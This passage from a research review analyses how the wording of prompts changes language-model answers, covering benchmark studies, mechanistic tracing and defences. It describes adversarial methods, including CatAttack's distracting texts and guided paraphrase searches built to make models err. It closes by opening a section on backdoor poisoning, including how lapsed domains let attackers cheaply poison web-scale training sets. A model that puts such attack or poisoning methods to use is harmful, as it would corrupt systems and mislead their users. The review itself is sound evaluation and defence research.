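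The prompt part also includes the effect of anything else that changes from one version of a question to the next. An answer outside the tag counts as wrong, which adds to the prompt part. Randomness in the model's output also adds to it, because the researchers ran each version only once. They therefore treat the prompt part as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### Stable averages and changing answers

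The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both teams found that paraphrases written by a model usually do little harm to average scores, with GPT-5 as the main exception. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with natural rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to read than the originals because they replace unusual phrasing with standard language. If the second explanation is right, neither study is a good guide to how models cope with the ways different people write.

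Hua and colleagues also collected the evidence that best settles the dispute. For each of their six tests, they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 templates, and three students marked the answers. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answer was either correct under every template or wrong under every template, which the researchers read as a sign that templates hardly matter. On the other 27 per cent, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, this share was 48 per cent. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring cannot be the cause. Random sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the models were set to pick the most probable token every time.

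The average score can stay very steady even when many individual answers change. On ARC-Challenge, the students found that 14 per cent of Gemma-2's answers changed between right and wrong. For a rough calculation, suppose that on 140 of a test's 1,000 questions, each new wording gives the model an independent 50 per cent chance of a correct answer. The number of correct answers among the 140 will average 70, with a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6, which is 0.6 of a percentage point on the whole test. Gemma-2's actual standard deviation was 0.5, about what we would expect even if its answers to one question in seven depended entirely on the wording.

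The students' marks also make it possible to compare the two studies on one scale. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that here treats the templates as if they were raters judging the same questions. When there are n templates and each answer is either right or wrong, kappa is directly related to the brittleness score:

kappa = 1 − (n / (n − 1)) × brittleness score

With 12 templates, their kappa of 0.79 on SimpleQA corresponds to a brittleness score of about 19 per cent, and their 0.67 on GPQA to about 30 per cent. The other four tests lie in between. With only 50 questions per test, these figures are rough, but they are clearly above zero and well below the half that Romanou and colleagues found for most models with published weights. Part of that difference probably comes from their typos and padding, and part from answers outside the tag.

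A new wording changes both the score and the answer. On these tests, rigid scoring explains most of the large swings in averages. But between a fifth and a third of the variation in correctness remains even when people mark the answers and the new wording is as harmless as a different label on the options. These changes cancel out over a thousand questions, so someone comparing two models on that many can mostly ignore them, but they still matter to someone asking a single question.

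### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict the finding that paraphrasing has only a mild effect. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite three tests, once with synonyms and once with rearranged grammar, such as passive sentences in place of active ones. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and rearranged grammar by 1.64. The researchers conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of sentence structure.

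An example from Kostić and colleagues suggests another explanation. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The version with synonyms changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who had studied psychology might hesitate over the new wording too. They told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but here it did not, and they describe no human check of the results. Rearranging the grammar leaves such names unchanged, which could by itself explain why it did less harm.

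The pattern of losses fits this suspicion. If the rewriting had spoiled a fixed share of the questions, every capable model should lose a similar amount and the ranking should hardly change. Eighteen of the 23 models scored above 60 per cent on the original MMLU, and with synonyms all 18 lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, even though they come from several companies and range from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The original and altered rankings were also nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. A weakness shared by all these models could produce the same pattern, so these results do not prove the suspicion.

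Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. Much of that correlation probably comes from the smallest models. The smallest scored 13 per cent on the original test and another small one scored 26, so neither had many points to lose.

On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less. One of these is SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The rewriting left the answer's own words in the passage unchanged, and synonyms made less difference than on MMLU. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected wording fell by 5.1 points, while a score based on similarity of meaning fell by only 1.9. One would expect a gap in this direction if exact matching exaggerates the damage. But the model started at 82.3 on exact matches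 and 95.9 on similarity, so the two drops aren't directly comparable, and both scores still fell.

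## Altered maths problems and how the error arises inside the model

School maths problems make a good test of sensitivity to wording because the correct answer follows from a few steps of arithmetic. An experimenter can change the names or numbers in a problem, or add an irrelevant sentence, and still know what the answer should be. Some researchers have concluded from models' failures on these altered problems that language models don't reason and only imitate solutions from their training data.

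### New names, new numbers and a useless clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, placing eight worked examples before every problem.

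Average accuracy was lower on the new versions than on the originals for 22 of the 25 models, though the results list identical figures for some pairs of related models, so the count may be slightly off. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53 to 41.4 per cent, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, while changing the numbers reduced it more. The researchers suspect that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data, which would make the original scores too high.

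The researchers also made the problems longer. Some versions add two clauses that require extra steps, such as applying a discount to large bills. Others add one clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, and the model has to work out how many kiwis he has. Both Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones.

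The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two models are early reasoning models, trained to work through a long series of steps before answering.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B (assistant) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
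| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal. Changing a name in a problem leaves the steps the same, so in their view a system that had understood the problem would solve both versions or neither. They hypothesise that models match a problem to similar ones from training and copy the solution steps. This would explain why models tend to turn statements about discounts into multiplication, whatever the context.

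Another experiment from the same year kept most of the wording and changed the mathematics instead. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems about people working together, where more workers make more products, and rewrote them to be about people walking together, where a larger group walks no farther. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 33.3 per cent and Gemini 1.5's from 94.7 to 19.3. The models often applied the old solution to the new problem, as would be expected if they were matching patterns. But the problems are modelled on a psychological test in which people make similar mistakes, so this mistake alone doesn't distinguish a model from a person answering hastily.

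### How much of the drop is noise?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalyses the published GSM-Symbolic results and argues that several are not statistically significant. The original test treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. But if a model has an 85 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems will typically vary by about 3.6 points by chance, so a drop of four or five points is weak evidence of a real decline.

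Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a child who has mastered a type of problem solves it practically every time, not with 85 per cent probability. They therefore care less about the average than about whether a model that solved a problem still solves it after the names are changed, which Gemma-2-9B did not always do.

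Their own figures allow a rough check on both positions. Gemma-2-9B's scores on the 50 sets of new problems had a standard deviation of 2.99 points, and the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. That gap is unremarkable, because the highest and lowest of 50 random draws usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. But the standard deviation itself shows that individual answers were unsteady. If the problems in a set are independent, its square is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the 100 problems, where pᵢ is again the share of versions that the model solves. That sum is 2.99², or 8.9, so the prompt part of the variance is 0.089. The total at 79.1 per cent accuracy is 0.791 × 0.209, or 0.165, which gives a brittleness score of about 54 per cent. Romanou and colleagues found roughly the same for most models with published weights, using quite different changes. (Some new numbers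 also make a problem harder, so not all of this comes from the surface of the text.)

The most careful retest is *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026). It reran 20 of the original models, all with published weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change when tested individually. Chance alone would produce a significant change in about one of the 20, so the effect remains. With only 100 original problems, the test could also easily miss a small drop in the other twelve.

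Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged unimportant. When the retest accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues argue that a slip in arithmetic shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning. Phi-2's results fit this view, since its drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation.

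Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma-2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 98.9 per cent of the equations it wrote out were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new problems. If a typical problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower its score by a little over two points, but the score fell by almost eight. Gemma-2-9B is one of only two models whose drop Długosz and colleagues attribute to patterns learned in training. For both models, the drop was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, so sensitivity to format might also explain it.

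### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

Noise can't explain the results with irrelevant clauses, where GPT-4o lost more than 30 points compared with the other new problems. But some of the clauses are arguably relevant. One problem gives the prices of loaves and muffins, says that the buyer gets ten of each, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation. People seldom state a condition for no reason, so a reader might assume that the question is about what remains. Both o1 models answered on that basis. The problem with the small kiwis is a fairer test, because small kiwis clearly still count as kiwis.

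Mirzadeh and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. In one experiment, they put eight other problems before each test problem. Each of the eight contained a useless clause and came with a solution that ignored it. These examples should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in those two small models. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of o1-preview, whose accuracy fell far less.

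We also don't know how people would score on these altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make mistakes too, but believe that such mistakes are very rare on simple arithmetic with pencil and paper. This is plausible when the names are changed, but less obvious when the problem contains an irrelevant clause written to look relevant. Only a test on schoolchildren would show whether they ignore such a clause.

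In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, unrelated texts to the end of maths problems, an attack they call CatAttack. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o proposed the texts, the relatively cheap model DeepSeek V3 attempted the altered problems, and another model judged the results. The researchers then tried the most effective texts on stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the likelihood of a wrong answer rose by more than 300 per cent, and that a single remark about cats' sleeping habits more than doubled it.

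Relative figures like these can sound worse than they are. If a model fails two problems in a hundred, a rise of 300 per cent means it fails eight and still solves 92. The researchers also selected the texts because they caused errors, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would handle a stray sentence that a student might leave in a question. But it shows that a text found with one model can mislead a stronger one, even when no careful reader would think the text relevant.

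### Where the effect stands in 2026

Newer models lose little when only the style of a problem changes. *TEMPER* (2026) compared problems with versions rewritten in emotional language. Of 14 open-source models, 13 did significantly worse on GSM8K, and 13 did so on a science test. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3, which had scored above 94 per cent on the originals, lost 1 to 3 per cent. These losses were not significant on the 200 to 400 problems tested, where a loss of 2 per cent on 300 problems is six problems. A small real effect is still likely, because all four models did worse.

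*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant, misleading passage. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as that of models with no reasoning mode, even though working through the steps might have helped them notice and ignore it. The models differ in much besides reasoning, so running the same model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a cleaner test.

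The claim that models don't reason at all now looks too strong. If a model can only copy familiar solutions, its accuracy should fall as problems need more steps. That happened for most models in the GSM-Symbolic study, but o1-preview scored 94.0 per cent with two clauses added and 93.6 per cent with one removed. Failure on one version of a problem also doesn't seem to show that success on the other versions involved no reasoning. The weaker claim that surface details affect the calculation when they shouldn't still holds after the retests. The effect is larger in small models than in large ones, and largest when the text contains something that looks as if it should be used.

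### From a rewritten number to a wrong answer

"$5" and "5 dollars" mean the same thing to a person, but a model receives them as different tokens in a different order, probably a dollar sign then a digit for the first, and a digit then a word for the second. Changing a name can have a wider effect, because if the new name splits into two tokens where the old one was a single token, every later token shifts by one position. The attention blocks then use different numbers from earlier in the text, even where the words are unchanged.

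In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced how these errors arise inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each an original and an altered version with the same answer. They changed the names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but failed the altered version.

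| Model | Flips, all pairs | New names | Rewritten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral's 45.1 per cent is 305 of all 677 pairs, including those where it failed the original problem, so it must have solved at least 63.1 per cent of the originals in the group with rewritten numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured only 56.2 per cent for a slightly later version of the same model on the full GSM8K. The choice of problems or the prompt may explain the difference. Some flips could also be scoring faults, because the models had to put their answers after a marker, and the scoring program might count "5 dollars" as wrong where it expects "5".

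The flip count also includes only answers that changed from right to wrong. Changes from wrong to right offset these in an average, which may be why new names flipped so many answers here but hardly moved the averages in GSM-Symbolic.

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the original and altered problems led to different predicted tokens. After each layer, they multiplied the running sum by the final table of weights to get the token the model would have chosen if it had stopped there.

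On average, the predictions diverged earlier in pairs that flipped than in pairs that didn't. The average layer of first divergence was 9.1 against 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 against 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 against 19.5 in Qwen. These models have 28 or 32 layers, so the differences are real but small. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, choosing the pair that diverged earlier would identify the flipped one only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

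The gap between the two sets of intermediate probabilities stayed low in pairs that didn't flip, much as the damage from removing a middle layer faded in Lad and colleagues' experiments. In Mistral, the gap for flipped pairs was about 1.7 times as large as for the others at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Part of this growth follows from the definition of a flipped pair, because the two answers differ and the researchers measured the probabilities where the model gives its answer. The difference at layer 4 is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

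### Copying activations from one run to another

Reading out predictions shows when two runs diverge but not which activations cause the error. To find those activations, Han and colleagues used activation patching. They saved the model's activations on the original problem, then ran the model on the altered problem and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the differing tokens with the saved ones. If the model then answered correctly, the information that caused the error must have passed through the replaced activations.

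In tests on 60 flipped pairs per model, copying at some layer restored the correct answer in 43 pairs for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The researchers conclude that errors pass through a narrow route in Llama and spread over many routes in Mistral and Qwen.

A second experiment makes this harder to interpret. When the researchers deleted the output of a single MLP block by setting it to zero, Qwen returned to the correct answer in 29 of the 60 pairs. Deletion adds no information from the original problem, yet it worked where copying the right activations had failed. Many of these answers may have been so close to changing that almost any disturbance could switch them back. The deletions would then be weak evidence of where the error came from. It would help to know how often the same deletions spoil a correct answer.

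The researchers tried to repair the errors by calculating the average difference between the activations for original and altered problems and using it to correct new runs. This fixed only 12.2 per cent of the flips in Llama, 7.2 per cent in Qwen and 5.2 per cent in Mistral. Llama's errors were the easiest to repair, as expected from the copying experiment.

### The first-order account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general explanation based on calculus. Let h be the D activations at some layer and p the probability that the model gives to a particular next token, such as the correct option. The gradient g lists how fast log p changes as each activation changes. If a new wording shifts the activations by a small amount Δh, then

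Δ log p ≈ g₁Δh₁ + g₂Δh₂ + … + g_DΔh_D

So a rewording matters if it moves the activations in a direction to which the answer is sensitive. The terms can also cancel. Write ‖g‖ for the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squares, and ‖Δh‖ for the length of the shift. The approximate change can't be larger than their product:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

A high limit on the change in log p allows a large change but does not make one likely. For example, in a model with just two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a shift of (1, 2) change log p by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which raises the probability by about a tenth. The limit is the product of the lengths of the gradient and the shift, 0.54 × 2.24, or about 1.2, which would allow the probability to more than triple.

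Liu and Chu measured both lengths in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift between two templates grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together, and conclude that language models fail to group prompts with the same meaning.

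That comparison isn't quite fair, because Liu and Chu first rescaled the image classifier's activations to length 1, so that only their direction counted. A shift of 70 would be impossible on that scale, where no two points are more than 2 apart. Part of the growth in the language models may come from a running sum that gets larger as each layer adds to it. A shift of 70 is also large for a formula meant for small shifts, and they acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

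Some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so the probability that the next token is a given option's letter may change even if the model's eventual answer does not. This problem is familiar from Hua and colleagues' work on scoring.

The researchers also tested whether the shift causes the difference in output. They ran a model on one prompt and, partway through, overwrote its activations with those from another prompt with the same meaning. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log p was 2.49 without overwriting, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the activations a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73 (a factor of about two) at three quarters.

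The difference between the outputs was expected to shrink. The later layers compute their output from the activations, so making the activations more alike should make the outputs more alike, whatever made them differ in the first place. Copying the activations completely at every position would remove the difference. Some of it remained, presumably because the overwriting left earlier positions unchanged and later attention blocks could still read from them. The experiment confirms the path the disturbance takes, but doesn't explain why training leads the model to handle two equivalent prompts so differently.

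The comparison of different kinds of change is easier to accept. In most cases, typos in one to three words shifted the activations most, followed by formatting slips such as an extra space, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking up tokens, whereas paraphrases leave most tokens intact. Romanou and colleagues found a similar order when they tested the accuracy of much larger models. The main text of Liu and Chu's paper reports that changing the order of tokens causes larger shifts than substituting a synonym, but its appendix reports the opposite.

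### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The first-order formula applies to a model of any size, as long as the shift is small, but the measurements generalise less well. The three models that Han and colleagues studied are almost the same size, yet copying activations fixed most errors in one and none in another. Since the results differ that much between models of similar size, there is little reason to expect a model a hundred times larger to match any of the three.

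These experiments didn't examine the thousands of tokens that modern reasoning models may write before the answer. A misread number could lead to a long solution to the wrong problem, or the model could correct the mistake partway through. Han and colleagues looked only at the position of the answer and note that the effect of a change may appear in earlier steps. Liu and Chu measured a single next token.

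## The worst wording of a prompt and how to reduce its effect

Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of a test's questions correctly under each of ten wordings. If its errors under different wordings are independent, it will answer 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the questions correctly under all ten. In practice errors often share a cause, which raises that figure. For example, a model that never learned a fact will miss a question about it under every wording. The average is 95 per cent whether or not the errors coincide, so it is a poor guide to accuracy under each question's worst wording.

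### Measurements of the worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, made an early measurement with everyday requests instead of exam questions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the model's reply was better, so 50 per cent means the two were equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 per cent across the original requests and their paraphrases. Its average was 54.86 per cent with the best wording of each request and 9.38 per cent with the worst, a difference of 45.48 points.

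The 9.38 per cent score combines the worst wording of each request, which might be the third paraphrase for one and the eighth for another, so it isn't the score of any single style of wording. It also depends on how many wordings the researchers tried. The worst score would average 21.01 per cent with two wordings, 13.95 with five and 9.93 with ten, so a twelfth wording would probably have lowered it a little further. Any randomness in the judge's verdicts also widens the gap.

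In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Each request had nine variants. Three rephrase the request, three add a compatible condition, and three change a condition or the task, so only the rephrasings preserve its meaning. GPT-5 met the conditions of 95.9 per cent of the original requests. It met the conditions of both the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4 per cent of requests, and of all ten versions for 78.4 per cent.

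Independent errors would have given about 85 and 66 per cent, so GPT-5's errors share causes. The effect is much stronger in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that passed 58.0 per cent of the originals. If its errors were independent, it would have passed all four wordings for 11 per cent of the requests, but it passed all four for 41.4 per cent.

Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which wording of a prompt will do badly. The worst wording for one model was seldom the worst for another. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it more, it chose correctly 59 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on the activations of a smaller Llama model did about as well as guessing. Dong and colleagues did better with a similar predictor, which scored 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.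 But their test mixed different requests, so the predictor may have learned to recognise difficult conditions rather than bad wordings.

Part of the difficulty is that a wording can suit one question and not another. Suppose one wording works only for a first question and another only for a second. Each wording scores 50 per cent, so neither looks worse than the other, yet each question has a wording that fails. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures this with

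interaction share = 1 − (gap between best and worst wording over the whole test) / (average gap on a single question)

The share is 100 per cent in the example, and would be 0 if the same wordings were best and worst for every question. It averaged 54 per cent across four models and exceeded 70 per cent on two of the tasks. Dropping the wording with the lowest overall score would therefore remove less than half of the problem.

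### Searching for a bad wording

A search guided by the model's own output finds bad wordings far faster than random variation does. A question with 20 words, each with one synonym, has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible wordings. If each word choice raises or lowers the probability of the right answer independently of the others, one combination is the worst, and random sampling would need about a million attempts to find it. Someone who can see the probability could change one word at a time, keep whichever version does worse, and reach the same combination after 21 measurements. Real changes interact, as the *Brittlebench* results on pairs of changes showed, so a real search may miss the worst wording, but each step still starts from the worst version found so far.

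Gradients give a searcher even more information. In the first-order formula from the previous section, a shift in the activations lowers log p the most when it points directly against the gradient, and the change is then about ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖. A shift of the same length in a random direction typically changes log p by only 1/√D of that, where D is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, a common number in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the guided shift is 64 times as effective. (Text allows only the shifts that actual tokens produce, so a searcher gets only part of this advantage.)

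Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tried a guided search on harmless factual questions. They trained a small model to paraphrase questions, at first rewarding it for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In a second stage, they also rewarded it when a paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B wrongly answer a question it had previously answered correctly. The table shows how often one paraphrase turned a right answer wrong on the TruthfulQA test before and after the second stage, counting only paraphrases that an LLM judge accepted as equivalent. The second stage also raised the share of acceptable paraphrases from 80 to 87 per cent, so the last two columns divide the rates by that share.

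| Model answering | Before | After | Before, per valid paraphrase | After, per valid paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 55% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 48% | 50% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 46% | 48% | 52% |

Feedback clearly helped against the Llama model, even though that model was not used in the training. CatAttack's texts also transferred from one model to another. For the two Qwen models, the adjusted gain is only four or five points on about 250 to 320 questions, which could be due to chance.

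Larger models made fewer errors, but still made some. On another set of questions, SimpleQuestions, 9.9 per cent of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong when the question was paraphrased once, and 26.0 per cent became wrong under at least one of five paraphrases. Some of these paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question. DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalence both during training and in the final test, so the paraphraser could have learned to change the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 doesn't detect. Yu and colleagues did some further validation, but accept that the judge's errors may still affect the results.

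A defence can also look better than it is when researchers test it only on wordings that a guided search found for the undefended model. Suppose they collect 100 wordings that mislead the model, add a defence, and find that only five still work. The defended model may have other weak points that those 100 wordings don't test. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to adapt their attacks to each defence.

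### Are high-scoring prompts steadier?

If good prompts were also stable, prompt writers could pursue both aims at once. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a rule, which they call a scaling law. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in ten ways, making 132,000 prompts. One model, Qwen-plus, answered them all, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction the researchers calculated the mean score over the eleven versions and the standard deviation, and fitted a straight line:

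mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in the means. But scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. When answers are marked right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the mean score, so it shrinks towards zero as p nears 1. The limit is looser on a scale of 1 to 100, but something similar happens if most good answers receive about the same high score. Any version that does badly then both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. Xie and colleagues describe no control for this.

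The linear relation between mean score and standard deviation could come from the choice of rewrites, without any general law. Six of the eleven versions contain irrelevant text, vague conditions or typos, which would probably lower scores. Suppose the other five score 93.6 and these six each score d points lower, with d varying between instructions. The mean then falls by 6d/11, or 0.545d, and the standard deviation is d√30/11, or 0.498d. This gives a slope of −1.095, very close to the measured −1.083. The match may be luck, since real scores are less regular than this.

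The link also seems weaker for typical instructions. Of the 12,000 instructions, 3,247 had both an above-median mean and a below-median standard deviation. There would be 3,000 with no link, and about 4,900 if both quantities followed a bell curve and the correlation were as strong as the fitted line implies. A minority of instructions with very low means and high standard deviations may account for much of the fit.

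Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. From the smallest Llama-2 chat model to the largest, the average rose from 19.52 to 29.18 and the standard deviation from 13.32 to 15.61. They concluded that increasing model size does not make models more robust. However, these averages are near the bottom of the scoring scale, where a higher average leaves more room for scores to vary, so the limits of the scale could explain both patterns.

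The study compares different instructions, and an easy one may score well in any wording, so the comparison doesn't show that improving the wording of a hard one will make its scores steadier. Xie and colleagues tested this separately with a program that rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. The spread fell in all six kinds of task, but by the judge's scores the mean also fell in two, from 78.85 to 72.55 in creative writing and from 83.49 to 81.47 in health. Some of the added stability comes from narrowing the task. For example, one rewritten prompt asks for a particular sorting method, while the original asked only for a function that sorts a list.

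### Rewriting the input or averaging over wordings

A simpler kind of rewriting aims only to repair the input before the model answers. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, showed a model pairs of damaged and clean questions, had it correct new questions, and then added instructions for solving them. On six sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy was 84.3 per cent on clean questions and 58.9 per cent with an irrelevant clause added, which their method raised to 74.0. On questions with scrambled letters, it reached 82.2 per cent, only two points more than simply showing the model worked solutions. They built the method from the same five kinds of damage on which they tested it, so the results don't show how well it works on other kinds.

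Letting a model rewrite a prompt without such examples can lower its scores. When Cao and colleagues let Llama-2-70B-chat rephrase requests freely, its average score fell from 29.18 to 15.65 and its worst from 9.38 to 1.02.

Averaging over wordings worked better. Cao and colleagues ran the model on all eleven wordings and averaged the probabilities for each next token, which produced a single answer scoring 31.36 per cent. This is 22 points above the old worst score, but much of the gain arises because all eleven wordings now share one answer, so the worst score is the same as the best. A fairer comparison is with the old average, which the new score beat by only 2.18 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, averaging lowered the score from 23.97 to 17.26. Averaging also takes several times as much computation, and a user who types one wording needs software to write the others.

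Numerical outputs are easier to average. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score progress on a task from images and an instruction. Averaging the scores over equivalent instructions reduced both instability and error in all five models tested.

The model can also try more than once if a program can check its answers, which few everyday questions allow. Dong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write three answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed the check. Qwen3-4B then succeeded on all ten versions of a request more often than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in their study, did with one answer per version.

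### Training for steadier answers

Training could remove the need for these extra steps, for example by penalising a model when its outputs differ between two wordings. Cao and colleagues tried a version of this on Llama-2-70B-chat. The spread narrowed slightly, but the average fell by 2.74 points and the worst score fell from 9.38 to 7.99. They suspect that the model learned too much from its own flawed answers.

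Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that comparing whole answers is part of the problem. Two summaries of a medical report may be almost identical and still name different diseases. Their method splits the answers into segments, matches them up and penalises the segments whose meaning has changed most. They report that this makes models more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases than methods that compare whole answers do, though only for summaries.

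Training on difficult paraphrases can make a model's answers more consistent without teaching it more facts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the output of their paraphraser and tested it on SimpleQuestions with up to eight paraphrases per question. The share of questions it answered correctly under every paraphrase rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent, while the share it answered correctly under at least one fell from 38.3 to 35.4 per cent. The gains held when three other models wrote the paraphrases and, to a lesser extent, on a second set of questions. But they did not train a new paraphraser against the fine-tuned model, which might have revealed new weak points.

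Sadrieh examined the gradients in such training. For each wording of an example, the training program calculates a gradient, which here lists how each weight should change. Ordinary training averages these lists. For 57 per cent of the weights, at least two wordings gave changes in opposite directions, and the average was about a fifth shorter than a typical gradient. Suppose five wordings produce changes of +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2 to one weight. The average is +0.6. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest entries in each gradient. Then, for each weight, it finds which sign has the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. If it discards none of the five, the result is +2.

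When training could change all the weights, Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards entries at random nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy, even though this approach might be expected to neglect the outvoted wordings. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29 per cent. Plain training on many wordings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers steadier. Two methods that penalise inconsistency helped on the training data but not on the test data. Sadrieh tested all the methods on a fixed set of wordings for each dataset, so a guided search might still find worse ones.

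## Does the number or the share of poisoned documents matter?

Souly and colleagues report that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number would grow in proportion to the data.

### How an outsider's text gets into training data

Anyone can publish a web page and hope that a crawler collects it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to make sure of it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the content separately. Owners sometimes let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a name next decides what later downloads contain. In 2023, control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images,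 would have cost $60. The researchers bought some lapsed domains and logged the requests that reached them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (Their own server returned only error messages.)

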